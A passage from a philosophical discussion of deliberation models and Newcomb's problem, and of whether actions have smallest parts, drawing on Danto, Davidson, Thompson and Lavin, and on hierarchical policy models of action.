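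Frank Arntzenius accepts such a resting point as the outcome of rational deliberation and calls it a mixed decision. But the agent still has to go through one of the doors, and its credences don't determine how it selects one. In a layered agent, some lower-level process could make the selection, which again raises the question of what fixes the probabilities of different realisations.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger applies models of this kind to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor has put money in a box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second, smaller prize behind. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about what the predictor did, while causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Some philosophers argue that an agent aware of its own beliefs and desires already has the evidence its act would provide,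 so the two theories agree. Others had used models of deliberation against this argument. Huttegger presents deliberative processes for which the argument works, and describes his proposal as modest.

Skyrms's model answers Spohn's objection by showing that probabilities for one's own acts can have a use in deliberation. It is less damaging to Levi's side because, as Liu and Price point out, Ramsey could accept such probabilities between revisions, as beliefs about a partly formed intention. The model also needs a list of alternatives and their utilities to start, so it too doesn't explain where those come from.

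### Whether actions have smallest parts

A policy hierarchy needs a bottom level of primitive actions, and many philosophers have thought that action in general does too. In the 1960s Arthur Danto argued that if a person could do each thing only by first doing something else, they could never begin. He concluded that there must be *basic actions*, which a person doesn't do by doing anything else. Moving an arm is the usual example. Davidson made a similar claim when he wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

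Michael Thompson challenged the idea that intentional actions have smallest parts in 2008. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from one end of a path to the other. They also intentionally push it to the halfway point, because that is part of getting it to the end. The same holds for the first quarter and the first eighth. If it holds for every part, no part is the smallest, and even raising an arm consists of further intentional actions.

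In 2013, Douglas Lavin challenged theories that build action from simpler components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such theories to a common reading of Wittgenstein's question about what is left over when one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. On that reading, the answer is a mental cause, such as an intention. If Lavin is right, the person's purpose runs through every phase of the movement, so one can't first identify a mere movement and then add a cause.

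Danto's regress is less damaging to Thompson than it looks, because the parts of pushing a stone needn't be steps that the person plans one by one. Someone who walks a mile also walks infinitely many shorter distances, and does so in a finite time. The regress would be fatal if a person had to make a separate choice for each part before starting on the next.

Defenders of basic action can answer that an action doesn't divide for ever into smaller intentional actions. A person can aim to push the stone to the halfway point, notice how the push is going and correct it. The push through the third millimetre is over before they could adjust anything, and they may not know it happened. Dezfouli and Balleine's experiment, in which people carried out pairs of actions without adapting the second to the result of the first, suggests that even fairly large parts of an action can lack separate control.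 Thompson can reply that a part may be intentional without separate control, since the person would still explain it by what they were doing as a whole. The dispute is then about whether a part needs separate control to be intentional, and an experiment on control can't settle that.

Formal models avoid some of this because they need only actions that are primitive in a given model. A model that treats a push as primitive leaves out its parts, but a finer model can represent the push as an option over movements of the hand and shoulder. Thompson's argument requires that a finer description always be possible, and the formalism allows this without requiring a finest one. The two models will agree about the push as long as the differences the coarser one omits don't affect anything else in it.

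Hierarchies capture part of what Thompson has in mind. The record of running options shows that the agent is pushing because it is opening the door, and the agent stops pushing once the door is open. A flat table that maps states to actions doesn't include this reason.

But the model treats the primitive push as a single event that a policy selects. It therefore represents a person who guides their shoulder throughout the push in the same way as one whose shoulder jerks forward in the right direction at the right time. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened because the thought of loosening it unnerved him, shows that the difference matters. A finer model could represent the guidance within the push by making each movement depend on how the last one went. But it would then treat those smaller movements as events to be selected, and the question of whether the person guided them would arise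 again.
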